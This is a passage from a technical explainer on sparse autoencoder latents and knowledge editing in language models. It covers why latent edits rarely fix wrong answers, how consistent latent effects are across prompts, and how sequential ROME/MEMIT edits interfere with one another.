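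Many of the predictive latents reflected the prompt's format, the topic or the letter of the correct option. Nourbakhsh and colleagues screened these out as far as they could. They also estimated how each remaining latent bears directly on the choice between two answers:

direct effect = activation × d · (u_right − u_wrong)

Here d is the latent's decoder direction, and u_right and u_wrong are the directions that raise the scores of the right and wrong answers. A latent can fire strongly on every wrong answer and still have zero direct effect if d is at right angles to u_right − u_wrong.

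The researchers selected 55 latents and changed them one at a time, by setting the activation to zero or to its average, or by raising it. Edits applied to the text of the question or the options corrected 0.189% of the wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for edits to randomly chosen active latents. In 41,280 trials, the edits corrected 35 wrong answers and made 36 right answers wrong. It isn't surprising that so few answers improved, because a latent that fires when the model's answer is uncertain can predict mistakes without containing any information about the right answer. The latents' activations alone would not have shown that editing them would correct so few answers.

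Selecting latents by their effect is better, although the effect may not carry over to other prompts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, introduced Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis to test this. In three SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they took the latents that SAEBench's trained mask selects for changing a city's country (for example, moving Paris to Japan). For each latent, they collected up to 64 prompts on which it fires, ablated it on each one, and recorded how the score of every word in the vocabulary changed. They measured these changes against the SAE's unedited reconstruction so that reconstruction error wouldn't count as an effect of the latent.

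This gives one vector of changes per prompt, and the average cosine between pairs of vectors shows how consistent the latent is. If the changes on three prompts point at 0°, 60° and 120°, the three cosines are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and the average is only 0.17. Very few latents pushed the output in one consistent direction:

| SAE | Latents with at least eight usable prompts | One consistent direction | Effects confined to a few dimensions |
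|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 14% |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 36% |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 30% |

Most of the others showed no clear pattern. Ablating a latent always subtracts the same direction from the hidden state, so the differences must arise in later layers, which combine that change with the rest of the prompt.

Some of this variation is desirable. A perfect "in France" latent should support "France" when the question is about the country and "euro" when it is about the currency, yet the analysis would count it as inconsistent. The comparison also leaves out the size of each effect, so a latent that hardly matters counts as much as an important one. Latents with no single consistent effect on the output can still be important. Hoang and colleagues ablated nine such latents involved in a word-matching task, and accuracy fell from 100% to 18%.

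An experimenter who edits latents to make the model place Paris in Japan therefore can't assume that its other answers will change to match. The edit that turns "France" into "Japan" might turn "euro" into "yen", leave it unchanged or produce a third currency. It might also change the answer about the mayor. The experimenter can only find out by testing the model on those questions too.

### Many edits to the same weights

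A single edit to Paris would be a small disturbance, but someone keeping a model up to date would make thousands. The change that ROME makes for a fact b can be written as ΔW_b = r_b q_bᵀ. The vector r_b is what the edit adds to the MLP's output, and q_b determines which subjects receive it. If k_a is the vector of neuron activations for an earlier subject a, the new edit shifts that subject's output by

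ΔW_b k_a = r_b (q_b · k_a)

ROME scales q_b so that q_b · k_b = 1, so the intended subject receives all of r_b. Ideally, q_b · k_a would be zero for every other subject a, but in practice it isn't.

Suppose each of 1,000 later edits shifts subject a's output by 0.01 times that edit's vector r, and all the vectors r have the same length. If they point in unrelated directions, the shifts partly cancel and add up to about 0.01 × √1,000, or a third of the length of r, which would weaken the earlier fact somewhat. If they all point the same way, the shifts add up to 0.01 × 1,000, or ten times the length of r, which would overwhelm the earlier fact and most others that pass through the layer.

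Long sequences of edits can seriously damage a model. AlphaEdit's scores on Llama-3-8B dropped to chance level between 2,000 and 5,000 edits, and after 10,000 sequential ROME edits to GPT-J, only about a fifth of the new answers remained. An edit can easily undo earlier ones if it is made without taking them into account. Other researchers have found that even a single ROME edit can sometimes make a model collapse.

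Reducing the overlap between edits limits their effect on unrelated prompts. Chen and colleagues added a penalty to MEMIT that makes the vectors r sparser, and tested it with 2,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B. On unrelated prompts, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's predictions was 2.23 with MEMIT alone and 0.65 with the penalty. This supports the interference explanation, but because they made the edits in one batch, it doesn't show how well the penalty would work over a long sequence of edits.

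The damage is probably uneven. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposes that an edit's side effects come mainly from correlations between the model's internal representations of different facts. Two French cities presumably have similar activations. If a later edit moves Lyon to Brazil and q_Lyon · k_Paris is 0.2, a fifth of the push towards Brazil also reaches Paris. That could weaken the new answer "Japan" and affect all four other questions, including the one about the mayor.

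SAE-based editors can have the same problem if their edits share parameters, as they do in MicroEdit. SCAN's edits share no parameters, so an edit about Lyon can't alter one about Paris. But a question about Paris could still trigger the Lyon edit if it activates enough of the latents stored for it.
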